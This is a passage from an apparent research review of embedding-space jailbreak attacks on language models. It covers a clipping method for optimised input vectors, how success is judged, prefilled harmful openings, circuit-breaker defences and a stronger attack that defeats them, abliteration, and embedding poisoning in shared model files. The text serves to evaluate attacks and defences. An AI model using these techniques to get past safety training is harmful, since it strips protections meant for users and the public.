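In the example, $R = \sqrt{2.5} = 1.58$, and doubling it gives the 3.16 found above. The corners are five times as far from the vocabulary mean as a typical token when $\alpha = 5$, and twenty times as far when $\alpha = 20$.

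In a space with thousands of dimensions, most of the box's volume lies towards its corners, much farther from the centre than the tokens are. A point drawn uniformly at random from the box has a root-mean-square distance of $\alpha R/\sqrt{3}$ from the centre, or about $2.9R$ for $\alpha = 5$. Signed steps also move all coordinates at once, so they push a vector towards a corner if the signs stay the same for long enough.

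The box is narrow along any single coordinate. If all 4,096 coordinates have the same spread, each $\sigma_h$ is $R/64$, and the boundary for $\alpha = 5$ is $0.08R$ from the centre. The clip therefore blocks a small displacement concentrated in one coordinate but allows a much larger one spread over all of them.

The intervals include most token values. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape, at most $1/\alpha^2$ of the tokens can lie more than $\alpha$ standard deviations from the mean in any one coordinate. The limit is 4% for $\alpha = 5$, 2% for 7, 1% for 10 and 0.25% for 20. In a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 4% is 1,280 tokens and 0.25% is 80.

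These limits apply to one coordinate at a time. A token is outside the box if any of its coordinates is outside, and different coordinates can exclude different tokens. In the example, setting $\alpha = 1.4$ gives bounds of ±0.99 and ±1.98. Two of the four tokens are then outside in the first coordinate and the other two in the second, so the box contains no tokens, even though the share outside in each coordinate is 50%, within Chebyshev's limit of 51%. With thousands of coordinates, the inequality alone cannot guarantee that the box contains even one token.

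Real vocabularies may have far fewer outliers. If every coordinate followed a normal distribution, only about 75 of 32,000 tokens would have any of their 4,096 coordinates more than five standard deviations from the mean, and probably none would have one more than seven away. Heavier tails would put more tokens beyond these limits. Anyone with the embedding table can count them.

### The box in a Llama model

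Xu and colleagues used a step size of 0.009, so without clipping, a coordinate can move by up to 0.9 in 100 steps and 9 in 1,000. Whether this is far depends on $\sigma_h$, which researchers can estimate from published measurements of embedding length.

Chung, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Language Model Pre-training by Reducing Embedding Variability*, write the length of one token's embedding as

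$$\|E(v)\|_2 = \sqrt{k\,(m_v^2 + \tau_v^2)},$$

where $m_v$ and $\tau_v$ are the mean and standard deviation of that token's own $k$ coordinates. They found $m_v$ close to zero in Llama-2 and three other model families, so the length divided by $\sqrt{k}$ is approximately $\tau_v$. The clip needs the spread of one coordinate across all tokens, which is a different quantity. But the two are related, because

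$$\sum_h \sigma_h^2 = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V} \|E(v)\|_2^2 - \|\mu\|_2^2.$$

If the vocabulary mean $\mu$ is small, a typical $\sigma_h$ is also about the typical embedding length divided by $\sqrt{k}$. Chacko and colleagues plotted this mean for Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32,000 tokens, and found its coordinates tightly grouped near zero. If the mean is not exactly zero, the true spread is slightly smaller than this estimate.

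Li and colleagues report an average text embedding length of 1.08 in LLaVA-1.5, which adds image input to a language model from the Llama family. For the same model, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, found an average of about 0.83 and a maximum of about 1.22. *Beyond Semantics* used captions from an image dataset, and the averages could differ because the embeddings of common words may not have the same typical length as those of the whole vocabulary. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) lists 4,096 coordinates for the original 7-billion-parameter Llama. At that width, dividing the two averages by $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ gives a spread of about 0.013 to 0.017 per coordinate.

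Training on images may have changed the embeddings. Li and colleagues compared two Qwen models with their image-reading versions and found that the average embedding length had fallen by about 1% in one and risen by about 12% in the other. The estimates therefore show roughly how large the box is, but not exactly where its boundary lies.

A single step of 0.009 is half to two-thirds of a standard deviation. A movement of 0.9 is about 53 to 69 standard deviations, and a movement of 9 is more than 500. If all 4,096 coordinates of a vector moved by 9, the vector would move a distance of 576, while token embeddings have a length of around 1.

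With the clip, the same estimates give the following distances from the vocabulary mean.

| $\alpha$ | Distance to the limit in one coordinate | Steps needed to reach the limit | Distance to a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.065–0.084 | 8–10 | 4.2–5.4 |
| 7 | 0.091–0.118 | 11–14 | 5.8–7.6 |
| 10 | 0.130–0.169 | 15–19 | 8.3–10.8 |
| 20 | 0.259–0.338 | 29–38 | 16.6–21.6 |

The step counts are correct only if the gradient keeps the same sign. Real gradients change sign, so coordinates may take longer to reach the limit or never reach it. Even if each sign were an independent coin toss, a coordinate would typically drift by about $0.009\sqrt{1000} = 0.28$ in 1,000 steps, which is beyond the limit for $\alpha = 10$ and close to it for $\alpha = 20$. The clip therefore probably affects many coordinates in long runs at all four settings.

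The region is still large compared with the tokens. The longest text embedding that Qi, Liu and colleagues measured was about 1.5 times the average length, while a corner at $\alpha = 5$ is about five times the average length from the origin. The region is even larger compared with the balls used in adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues set the radius of the ball around each prompt token to 5 to 10% of the average embedding length, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same range.

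The box scales with $\sigma_h$, so a given multiplier has the same statistical meaning in every model, but a given step size does not. Li and colleagues measured an average embedding length of 1.09 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3,072 coordinates, and 0.80 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 3,584. The same calculation gives standard deviations of about 0.020 and 0.013. A step of 0.009 is therefore less than half a standard deviation in the first model and about two-thirds in the second, so an attacker who moves to another model with the same $\alpha$ may reach the boundary in fewer or more steps.

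### How length can affect the model

Xu and colleagues proposed the clip to prevent repetitive answers. Clipping can do this only if extreme coordinates are somehow connected to bad text. Li and colleagues describe one way the length of an input vector affects later processing, although they studied images, not attacks.

In most current language models, each layer rescales its input vector to a standard size, computes an update from it and adds the update to the original vector. Because of the rescaling, the size of the update hardly depends on the length of the vector. A long vector therefore changes direction less than a short one. If the vector has length $\|x\|$, the update has length $C$ and the angle between them is $\phi$, the vector turns by an angle $\theta$ with

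$$\tan\theta = \frac{C\sin\phi}{\|x\| + C\cos\phi}.$$

Adding an update of length 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees, a vector of length 5 by 11 degrees, and a vector of length 576 by about 0.1 degrees. Free vectors that have moved very far could therefore pass through many layers with little change in direction, and the clip would prevent this by limiting their length.

Evidence from images is mixed on whether longer vectors change direction more slowly. In LLaVA-1.5, image vectors have an average length of about 40, and Li and colleagues found that they changed direction more slowly than text vectors. In Ovis-2.5, image vectors had an average length of 64 and text vectors 1.38, yet both changed direction at similar rates. LLaVA-1.5 also describes images coherently, even though its average image vector is longer than the corner distance of the box at $\alpha = 20$,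 which is about 22 by the larger estimate. Long vectors therefore need not ruin the output of a model that has trained on them.

A text-only model has had no such training, and the optimiser adjusts its free vectors only to produce the target output. The length of these vectors may be one reason the model's answers deteriorate, but clipping also changes their direction, so a better result with clipping would not show that length was the cause.

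### Variance or standard deviation

All the calculations above set the limits a multiple of the standard deviation away from the mean. Xu and colleagues define $\Sigma$ as the variances of the coordinates, and their printed algorithm adds and subtracts $\alpha\Sigma$ without taking a square root. Taken literally, the algorithm sets the limits at $\mu_h \pm \alpha\sigma_h^2$.

In the two-dimensional example, the literal version changes the shape of the box. With variances of 0.5 and 2 and $\alpha = 2$, the limits become ±1 and ±4, so clipping moves $(1.6, -3.0)$ to $(1, -3)$. The first coordinate's range is narrower than before and the second's is wider, because squaring shrinks numbers below 1 and enlarges numbers above 1.

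In a Llama model every typical spread is far below 1, so the literal box is smaller by a factor of $1/\sigma_h$, or about 60 to 77. A coordinate could move only 0.0008 to 0.0014 from its mean for $\alpha = 5$, and only 0.003 to 0.006 for $\alpha = 20$. A step of 0.009 from the mean would overshoot all of these limits. At $\alpha = 5$ the step is longer than the whole interval, so after one iteration every coordinate with a nonzero gradient would sit at one end or the other, which would limit the attack to two values for each coordinate.

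If token values followed a normal distribution, the first clip at $\alpha = 5$ would also reset about 93 to 95% of the coordinates of randomly chosen starting tokens. The corners of the clipping region would be only 6 to 8% as far from the vocabulary mean as a typical token is. The region is similar in size to the balls used in adversarial training, but it is centered on the vocabulary mean instead of a word in the prompt.

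The attack could still work in such a small box, because the first layer's rescaling enlarges short vectors and preserves their direction. A successful attack therefore doesn't show which version Xu and colleagues ran. The step size is better evidence, because it suits a box that takes a coordinate ten or twenty steps to cross and makes little sense for one that takes a single step.

Standard deviations also make more sense because they grow in proportion to the embeddings. If a model's embeddings were twice as large, their standard deviations would double, but their variances would quadruple. So $\alpha = 5$ would keep its meaning only if the limits were based on standard deviations. Xu and colleagues probably used standard deviations and mislabelled them, but the printed definition and algorithm do not confirm this.

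## What the clipping experiments found

Xu and colleagues report that clipping raised the attack success rate from 62% to 83% when they ran the attack for 1,000 iterations with 40 free vectors. But the attack without clipping had already reached 83% at iteration 100, so clipping mainly prevented a later decline. It is unclear how much the free vectors contributed beyond making the model write the opening words.

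### The setup

The experiments used a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. The targets came from a dataset that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), several of whom also worked on the clipping paper, compiled for *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models*. The dataset pairs each harmful question with an affirmative opening, and the clipping experiments used only the openings. The researchers ended every target with the start of a numbered list so that the answers would share a format.

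They ran the attack with 1, 40 or 100 free vectors. These started as random tokens, Gaussian noise around the vocabulary mean, or a mixture of the two. They checked the model's output at iterations 100, 500 and 1,000, using greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. The same vectors therefore always produce the same text. The success rate at iteration $K$ is

$$\text{ASR@}K = \frac{\text{number of targets whose output at iteration } K \text{ is a success}}{\text{number of targets}}.$$

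In Xu and colleagues' checkpoint rates, a target that succeeds at iteration 100 and fails at iteration 1,000 counts as a failure at iteration 1,000. It would count as a success in Schwinn and colleagues' cumulative rates. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their rates do not measure how often the attack succeeds overall.

### What counted as a success

Xu and colleagues sorted the model's outputs into five categories:

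- random output, which is incoherent
- repetitions of the same text
- irrelevant text, which has no connection to the target
- refusals, in which the model writes the target output and then a phrase such as "I am sorry"
- jailbreak text, in which the model writes the target output and adds relevant information

The researchers then devised a rule to detect jailbreak text automatically. The rule counts an output as a success if it begins with the target output, contains no phrase from a list of refusals, and has no more than 50% repeated tokens after the target.

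Xu and colleagues state that this rule excludes the other four categories. However, the rule does not test relevance or coherence. If the pancake model wrote "Sure, here is a pancake recipe:" and continued with a history of the railways, the output would pass. Random words after the opening would also pass if they were varied enough.

The limit on repetition corrects a weakness in the keyword check that Schwinn and colleagues used in February 2024, which accepted a repeated phrase as a success. However, the paper doesn't define a repeated token. If each word counts as a token, the sentence "Pour the batter into the pan and heat the pan until the batter sets" has 14 tokens. Five of them (36%) have already appeared earlier in the sentence, but eight (57%) occur more than once, so the sentence passes under the first definition and fails under the second. Longer answers also reuse more common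 words, and the paper doesn't give the length of the answers.

The list of refusal phrases is a known source of error. *A Comprehensive Study* compared several automatic methods with hand labels for 1,068 answers. A list of refusal phrases was right 78% of the time, GPT-4 87.4%, and a classifier the researchers had trained for the task 92%. The additional checks in the clipping paper may have improved on 78%, but Xu and colleagues don't report testing their rule against human labels. Using a language model as the judge might not have helped. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a human audit in which leading judge models did no better than chance, on average, when applied to the outputs of attacks.

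### Results without clipping

The following table gives the success rates without clipping.

| Free vectors | Starting input | Iteration 100 | Iteration 500 | Iteration 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random token | 75% | 87% | 85% |
| 1 | Gaussian | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 40 | Random tokens | 77% | 53% | 58% |
| 40 | Gaussian | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| 40 | Mixture | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 100 | Random tokens | 67% | 42% | 27% |
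| 100 | Gaussian | 72% | 38% | 18% |
| 100 | Mixture | 65% | 40% | 30% |

With 40 or 100 vectors, the success rate was highest at iteration 100 for every starting input. With a single vector it peaked at iteration 500 and then barely fell. Schwinn and colleagues had seen a similar effect, in which extra vectors gave the attack more room to overfit.

Xu and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition and give an example, but they do not report how many outputs fell into each category. Some of the late failures could be refusals or incoherent text. Greedy decoding can also make a model repeat itself, so the decline might be smaller with random sampling.

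The type of starting input mattered less than the number of vectors. The largest gap between types was 17 percentage points, with 40 vectors at iteration 500. Xu and colleagues report no repeated runs, so this gap could be due to which random inputs they drew. They conclude that once an attacker has chosen the target, the nature and format of the starting input no longer matter.

The paper describes an exception to this conclusion. When the researchers drew the starting vectors from a standard normal distribution, the model produced random output. The standard deviation was 1 in every coordinate, about 60 to 77 times the estimated spread of a Llama model's token embeddings. In 100 steps of 0.009, a coordinate can move by at most 0.9, so most coordinates would still be far from values typical of token embeddings. Starting instead from noise with the vocabulary's mean and spread largely removed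 the problem. The paper gives no success rates for the standard normal inputs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Results with clipping

Xu and colleagues used a Gaussian start for the clipped runs with a single vector and a mixture for those with longer inputs. At each length, the chosen start had the highest success rate without clipping at iteration 1,000, so this choice did not exaggerate the final benefit of clipping.

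| Free vectors | Multiplier | Iteration 100 | Iteration 500 | Iteration 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No clip | 68% | 90% | 88% |
| 1 | $\alpha = 5$ | 5% | 18% | 8% |
| 1 | $\alpha = 7$ | 32% | 52% | 63% |
| 1 | $\alpha = 10$ | 63% | 73% | 85% |
| 1 | $\alpha = 20$ | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | No clip | 83% | 70% | 62% |
| 40 | $\alpha = 5$ | 82% | 87% | 83% |
| 40 | $\alpha = 7$ | 83% | 82% | 82% |
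| 40 | $\alpha = 10$ | 82% | 58% | 62% |
| 100 | No clip | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| 100 | $\alpha = 5$ | 70% | 58% | 60% |
| 100 | $\alpha = 7$ | 65% | 63% | 60% |
| 100 | $\alpha = 10$ | 67% | 47% | 45% |

With 40 vectors, a clipping multiplier of 5 or 7 kept the success rate above 80% throughout. A multiplier of 10 was worse than no clipping at iteration 500 and no better at iteration 1,000. With 100 vectors, a multiplier of 5 or 7 raised the final success rate from 30% to 60%, although the rate still fell a little after iteration 100.

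With a single vector, clipping at $\alpha = 5$ cut the final success rate from 88% to 8%. Success rose with the multiplier and reached 95% at $\alpha = 20$. Xu and colleagues suggest that the attack needs a larger space to explore when it has only one vector. One vector has a fortieth as many adjustable numbers as 40 vectors, so a small box constrains it much more tightly. The paper mentions results from $\alpha = 2$ upwards but tabulates none below $\alpha = 5$.

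The pattern is further evidence that the limits were multiples of the standard deviation and that the printed algorithm, which uses variances, is wrong. With variances, even the corners of the box at $\alpha = 20$ would be only about a third as far from the vocabulary mean as a typical token. Results so close to the unclipped ones would be surprising in such a small region. They are easier to explain if the box was large enough that clipping no longer restricted the attack much.

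### Clipping compared with stopping early

An attacker could avoid the late decline by stopping sooner. With 40 vectors, the unclipped attack reached 83% at iteration 100, close to the 87% that the clipped attack reached at its best checkpoint. With one vector, the best rates were 90% without clipping and 95% with it. With 100 vectors, they were 65% and 70%, but the unclipped attack reached 72% when it started from Gaussian noise, higher than any clipped result at that length.

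The best stopping point may be even earlier than iteration 100, the first checkpoint. In 2023, Schwinn and colleagues needed fewer than nine passes on average to trigger the target output, though they started from inputs that included the instruction. The published tables don't show whether the unclipped attack did better at iteration 20 or 50 than at 100.

Xu and colleagues value the clip for its stability, arguing that a robust method's output should stay good however long the method runs. Stability helps when the attacker doesn't know when to stop. The best checkpoint came at iteration 100 with 40 vectors but at iteration 500 with one. Stability also makes the results of tests with a fixed number of iterations less dependent on that number.

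However, the clip's multiplier also needs tuning. Xu and colleagues found 7 the most effective overall, but with a single vector it reduced the final success rate from 88% to 63%. They recommend combining short inputs with the clip and loosening it for very short ones. An attacker with a private copy of the model can also save several outputs and keep the best, so a decline at iteration 1,000 would do little more than waste computation.

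### How certain the improvement is

Xu and colleagues do not state how many targets they used, but their percentages are consistent with 60. Every percentage in their two tables ends in 0, 2, 3, 5, 7 or 8, the only final digits a fraction of 60 can round to. *A Comprehensive Study* confirms the number, since the dataset contains 60 questions, ten in each of six categories, and that study reports its own success rates as fractions of 60. The improvement from 62% to 83% is therefore from 37 successes to 50.

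For tests this small, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. The usual method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, tends to understate the uncertainty. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. If $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate, $n$ is the number of targets and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

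$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

The 95% interval for the success rate is 49% to 73% for 37 successes and 72% to 91% for 50. If the two results came from separate sets of targets, the 95% interval for the improvement would be about 6 to 36 percentage points.

Because both runs used the same targets, comparing them target by target gives a more sensitive test. If the attack succeeded on $c$ targets only without the clip, it must have succeeded on $13 + c$ only with the clip, since the total rose by 13. The paper doesn't give $c$, but $c$ is at most 10 because the clipped attack failed on only ten targets. If clipping made no difference, then on each target where only one version succeeded, either version would be equally likely to be the one that did. The two-sided probability of a split at least this uneven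 would then rise from 0.0002 at $c = 0$ to 0.035 at $c = 10$, staying below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

This calculation assumes the researchers chose the comparison in advance. The tables contain 30 comparisons of clipped and unclipped results, and the abstract features one of them. But the improvement was almost the same with $\alpha = 7$, and it was larger with 100 vectors, where successes doubled from 18 to 36. So clipping probably improved the late results on this model. The smaller differences are much less certain. The increase from 88% to 95% with a single vector is a difference of four targets, and the difference between 83% and 87% is two targets.

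The intervals also leave out variation between runs. An attack started from a different random input might succeed on different targets, but Xu and colleagues give no error bars. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that even the 100 to 500 prompts in common safety datasets are too few to compare methods reliably.

### When the attack chooses the opening

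The attack optimises the vectors until the model writes the target output, so a successful opening shows little about the model. Chen and colleagues later got a model to produce 150 random characters from a single free vector. What matters is the text that follows the opening, and the loss ignores it. If $x$ is the input, $y^\star$ the target output and $r$ the rest of the answer, then

$$p(y^\star, r \mid x) = p(y^\star \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y^\star),$$

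and the attack increases only the first factor on the right.

The equation also shows why the attacker doesn't have to ask a question. The opening names the topic and introduces an answer, so the pancake model may write a recipe because of its own opening, even if the free vectors contain nothing about pancakes.

Qi and colleagues use the same decomposition to describe an extreme form of shallow safety training. Training could reduce the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero and leave the probability of everything after it at 1. The whole answer would then have zero probability, so the model would seem safe, but anyone who got past the first token would get the rest. Qi and colleagues argue that attacks such as GCG, which optimise only for an affirmative opening, exploit this weakness. Fine-tuning appears to exploit it too. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful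 examples, the predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps.

When Qi and colleagues supplied the opening of the answer, without optimising the input, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output in 42.1% of cases after five supplied tokens and in 57.0% after 40. These rates are not directly comparable with the clipping results, because Qi and colleagues used different questions, kept the question in the input and had GPT-4 judge the answers. But they show that an opening alone can account for many successes.

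Xu and colleagues needed a control run to separate the two effects. They would give the same model each of the 60 openings without the optimised vectors and apply the same success rule. If the model continued successfully about 83% of the time, the vectors would have contributed only the opening, which someone with the weights can insert directly. A much lower rate would show that the vectors also made a later refusal less likely.

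The control could also score higher than the attack. Without clipping, the success rate with 40 vectors fell from 83% to 62%, although the target outputs stayed the same. If the model was still writing the openings, the vectors must have been making the continuations worse. Clipping would then be limiting damage caused by the attack, and its benefit would be little evidence of how well the attack overcomes safety training.

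The control remains relevant to newer models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that supplied openings could elicit harmful answers from every model they tested. They gave their baseline without openings the same number of attempts.

A model trained to recover from a harmful opening would be a harder test for embedding attacks. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They also included ordinary instructions so that the model would stay useful. With 40 tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the rate of harmful output fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG's success rate on the instructions released by Zou and colleagues fell from 65.6% to 19.0%. An embedding attack that still worked on this model would probably have to do more than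 produce a harmful opening.

Later training methods also suppress harmful text further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method that does so between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard direct preference optimization. Choosing the answer's opening may therefore not achieve the high success rates seen on an older Llama model when the target's safety training covers more of the answer.

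The clipping results don't show that the answers were correct, because the success rule would accept an answer that was wrong and unusable, such as a pancake recipe made with cement. Xu and colleagues say they checked the outputs they released to make sure none contained practical instructions. They may have removed usable answers or found none.

### Which model, and compared with what

Xu and colleagues call their model "LLaMa7b" and do not say whether it was a base model or a chat model. This matters because a base model has no safety training for an attack to overcome. It was probably the chat model, because they say they chose the same model as Schwinn and colleagues, who used Llama-2-7B-chat in 2023. They also list refusals after the target output as one of their five categories, and a base model would rarely refuse at that point.

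Even with a chat model, the result may depend on the markers that normally separate the user's turn from the assistant's. Xu and colleagues do not mention any markers around the free vectors. In *A Comprehensive Study*, omitting the marker that closes the user's turn increased the share of successful jailbreak prompts on Llama-2 from 3.3% to 13.9%. Beyer and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 77% of prompts against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one standard chat format, but on 47% without the system message. According to *Any-Depth Alignment*, a model's internal signal of harm is concentrated in the tokens that open the assistant's turn. If those tokens were missing, their absence may have made the model less likely to refuse, regardless of the clip.

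Xu and colleagues also ran the attack on Vicuna and say the patterns were similar. They left these results out of the paper and refer readers to their code repository, so the published evidence comes from one model.

The paper does not compare the method with token-space jailbreaks, but *A Comprehensive Study* had tested several on Llama-2 with the same 60 questions. GCG succeeded on 17 (28%) with up to 500 iterations. The gap between 28% and the clipping results suggests that attacks with free vectors are more effective, but the studies used different success rules, and the GCG prompts included the question. Leaving the question out seems easier with free vectors than with text. When Schwinn and colleagues tried a GCG attack in 2023 with the topic only in the target, they found it difficult to get the model to comply.

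Xu and colleagues present the clip and this freedom from a set question or suffix as their main contributions. They also hope that continuous attacks will help researchers understand which regions of embedding space a model can interpret. *A Comprehensive Study* had already shown, without this attack, that the model's refusals could fail on these questions. In that study, a collection of ready-made text jailbreaks succeeded on all 60.

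## Mid-2024 onward: who can alter embeddings, and what the attacks test

Xu and colleagues attacked a Llama model that had no special protection against embedding attacks. That same summer, two groups ran embedding attacks on models with a new defence, and their success rates differed by more than 80 percentage points. Both groups considered the attack unrealistic against a closed model, whose users normally can't choose its input vectors, so it is unclear what a defence's failure under such an attack means for the model's users.

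### Circuit breakers

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, June 2024) proposed the defence. Andy Zou had also led the work on GCG. Circuit breaking tries to stop a harmful answer even after a compliant opening. It changes the model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute as it processes text.

The training uses two sets of examples, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations and refusals. Let $h(x)$ be the original model's activations on a text $x$, and $h'(x)$ those of the model in training. For a harmful example $x_s$ and a harmless one $x_r$, the training minimises

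$$c_s \max\left(0,\; \frac{h(x_s)\cdot h'(x_s)}{\|h(x_s)\|_2\,\|h'(x_s)\|_2}\right) + c_r\,\|h(x_r) - h'(x_r)\|_2.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the old and new activations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The first term therefore turns the activations behind harmful answers until they are perpendicular to the old ones, and has no effect beyond that. The second term holds the activations on harmless text in place. The weight $c_s$ starts high and falls during training while $c_r$ rises from zero, until the two are equal. If the training works, a model that starts a harmful answer soon switches to a refusal or nonsense.

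For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the researchers deleted the requests from the harmful examples and kept only the answers, because the model would otherwise have refused. The defence should therefore not depend on a harmful request in the input. This makes it relevant to Xu and colleagues' attack, whose input contains no request, but they did not test the attack on a model with this defence.

The following table gives some of the success rates that Zou and colleagues reported on the HarmBench benchmark.

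| Attack | Mistral-7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied opening | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Embedding attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Supplying the opening of the answer had almost stopped working, so the defence seemed to correct the weakness that Qi and colleagues had described. The embedding attack succeeded more often than the other two but still failed on most requests. For comparison, the researchers tested a Mistral model that other developers had trained specifically against GCG. GCG succeeded on 7.8% of requests to that model, and the embedding attack succeeded on 46.3%.

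### A stronger attack on the same models

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, were suspicious of the embedding attack's low success rates because work on other kinds of models had found that a continuous attack with no bound should always succeed. They acknowledged that this might not hold for language models, but Chen and colleagues' later experiments with random characters suggest that it does. The original results also gave reason for suspicion, since the attack had failed on about a fifth of the requests to the ordinary Llama-3 model, which had no circuit breakers.

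Schwinn and Geisler changed the attack's search method and starting point. Without further tuning, its success rate rose from 15.7% to 57.2% on the Mistral model with circuit breakers and from 9.6% to 51.7% on the Llama model. They then generated several answers during each attack and counted a request as a success if any of the answers was harmful. On that measure, the attack succeeded on every request to both models.

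The rise to between 50% and 60% is the fairer measure of how weak the first attack was. The rest of the increase comes from counting any success among several answers, as Schwinn and colleagues' cumulative rates did. The automatic judge probably did not inflate the result. Schwinn and Geisler read 20 outputs it had classed as harmful and found one error. They found three errors among 20 it had classed as harmless.

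The improved attack also reached 100% on Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B and an ordinary Mistral model. Because every model reached the maximum, the test cannot show whether circuit breakers made an attack take more time or computation, only that they did not stop an attacker who has the weights and can try repeatedly.

A low success rate can come from a weak attack instead of a strong defence, as Carlini and colleagues found with text attacks. An unbounded embedding attack is easy to check, because it should defeat an undefended model almost every time. If it doesn't, its failures against a defended model are weak evidence for the defence. Schwinn and Geisler recommend embedding attacks as a sanity check and advise caution when reporting high robustness to them.

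### What the attack can show about text

Embedding attacks are hard to use on closed models because the attacker needs gradients, which a company that keeps its weights secret does not provide. Vectors optimised on a different model do not transfer, and may have the wrong number of coordinates. Zou and colleagues call the attack an unrealistically strong threat model for language models, and Schwinn and Geisler use the same words about proprietary models.

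The case in favour is that every text is also a sequence of vectors. An attacker who can choose any $n$ vectors can choose the embeddings of any $n$ tokens, so the lowest loss that vectors can approach is at most the lowest that text can reach:

$$\inf_{z \in \mathbb{R}^{n \times k}} \mathcal{L}(z) \;\le\; \min_{v \in V^n} \mathcal{L}(E(v)).$$

If no sequence of vectors can make the pancake model give a recipe, then no text of the same length can either. The reverse does not follow, because a model may comply when given vectors that are far from any text and still refuse everything a person could type.

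The inequality compares the best possible inputs, which an experiment's search may not find. The first attack on circuit breakers found inputs far worse than the best possible, so its failures were no evidence about whether text attacks would work. A low loss also does not guarantee a harmful continuation. With clipping, the inequality covers only text whose token embeddings all lie inside the box, so a model that withstood the clipped attack might still be vulnerable to other text.

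The test therefore provides little evidence in favour of a defence unless the defence withstands a strong embedding attack. None of the models that Schwinn and Geisler attacked withstood one.

### Open weights

The objection about access doesn't apply to a model whose weights anyone can download, but the attacker then has other options too. *TamperBench* (2026), a framework for testing models against tampering, mentions low-cost fine-tuning and "abliteration", which removes from the weights a direction associated with refusals. An attacker who only wants answers can change the weights, so blocking the embedding attack would not make an open model safe if these other methods still worked.

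How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson, May 2026) estimates that the best open models are four months behind the best closed ones. The gap averaged 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which the group compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). The institute describes open weights as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because a developer can't recall copies already downloaded. It also lists private hosting and freedom from a provider's control among the benefits of open weights.

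These estimates overstate what most attackers could do at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) describes a Mozilla report that reached a similar figure, 4.4 months, but based it on models running on hosted servers. Kimi K3, one of the largest, has weights that take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for it lists at least 64 accelerator chips. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on a single server scores 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. An embedding attack needs more memory than ordinary use because the attacker must also compute gradients, so it is easiest to run against smaller models, which are generally less capable.

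### Images, altered files and servers

Freely chosen vectors are one of several kinds of continuous input. A user of a multimodal model can send it images, as in Carlini and colleagues' experiments, but this limits the user to vectors that the image encoder can produce. Finding a suitable image by gradient descent still requires white-box access to the encoder and the language model, but the result is an ordinary image file that the attacker could upload to someone else's hosted copy of the same model.

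The operator of the hosted copy controls whether it accepts pictures and can train it to resist altered ones. Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to the multimodal model LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B and attacked it with 133 harmful requests, each accompanied by an altered picture. They let each pixel change by up to 32 on the 0-to-255 scale, twice the limit Kurakin and colleagues had chosen. The model complied with 84% fewer requests than it did without circuit breakers. Schwinn and Geisler re-examined only the text models, so it is unclear whether a better search would overturn the image result too.

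People who package and share models can also alter embeddings. In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who uploads a copy of an open model with added code. When a prompt contains certain words, the code shifts their embeddings before they reach the first layer, without changing the weights or the text of the prompt. The attack's average success rate was 96.43% on 150 harmful requests to six open models. *Circumventing Safety Alignment in Large Language Models Through Embedding Space Toxicity Attenuation* (2025) describes a related attack that weakens the parts of the embeddings that trigger refusals.

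Yuan and colleagues chose their method after testing ten requests on Llama-2 with shifted embeddings. Small shifts still led to refusals. Larger shifts produced a mix of harmful and partly off-topic answers, and the largest produced unrelated answers or gibberish. The middle range matters most to an attacker, because there the model no longer refuses but can still answer the request.

Whom the attack would harm is less clear. An organisation that offers a downloaded model to its own customers, believing the safety training is intact, is a more plausible victim than a person who wants a model without refusals. That person can download one openly and would gain little from a disguised copy. An attacker whose code runs on the organisation's computers could also do worse than alter embeddings. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example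 of a model file that deletes everything on the developer's machine when it loads.

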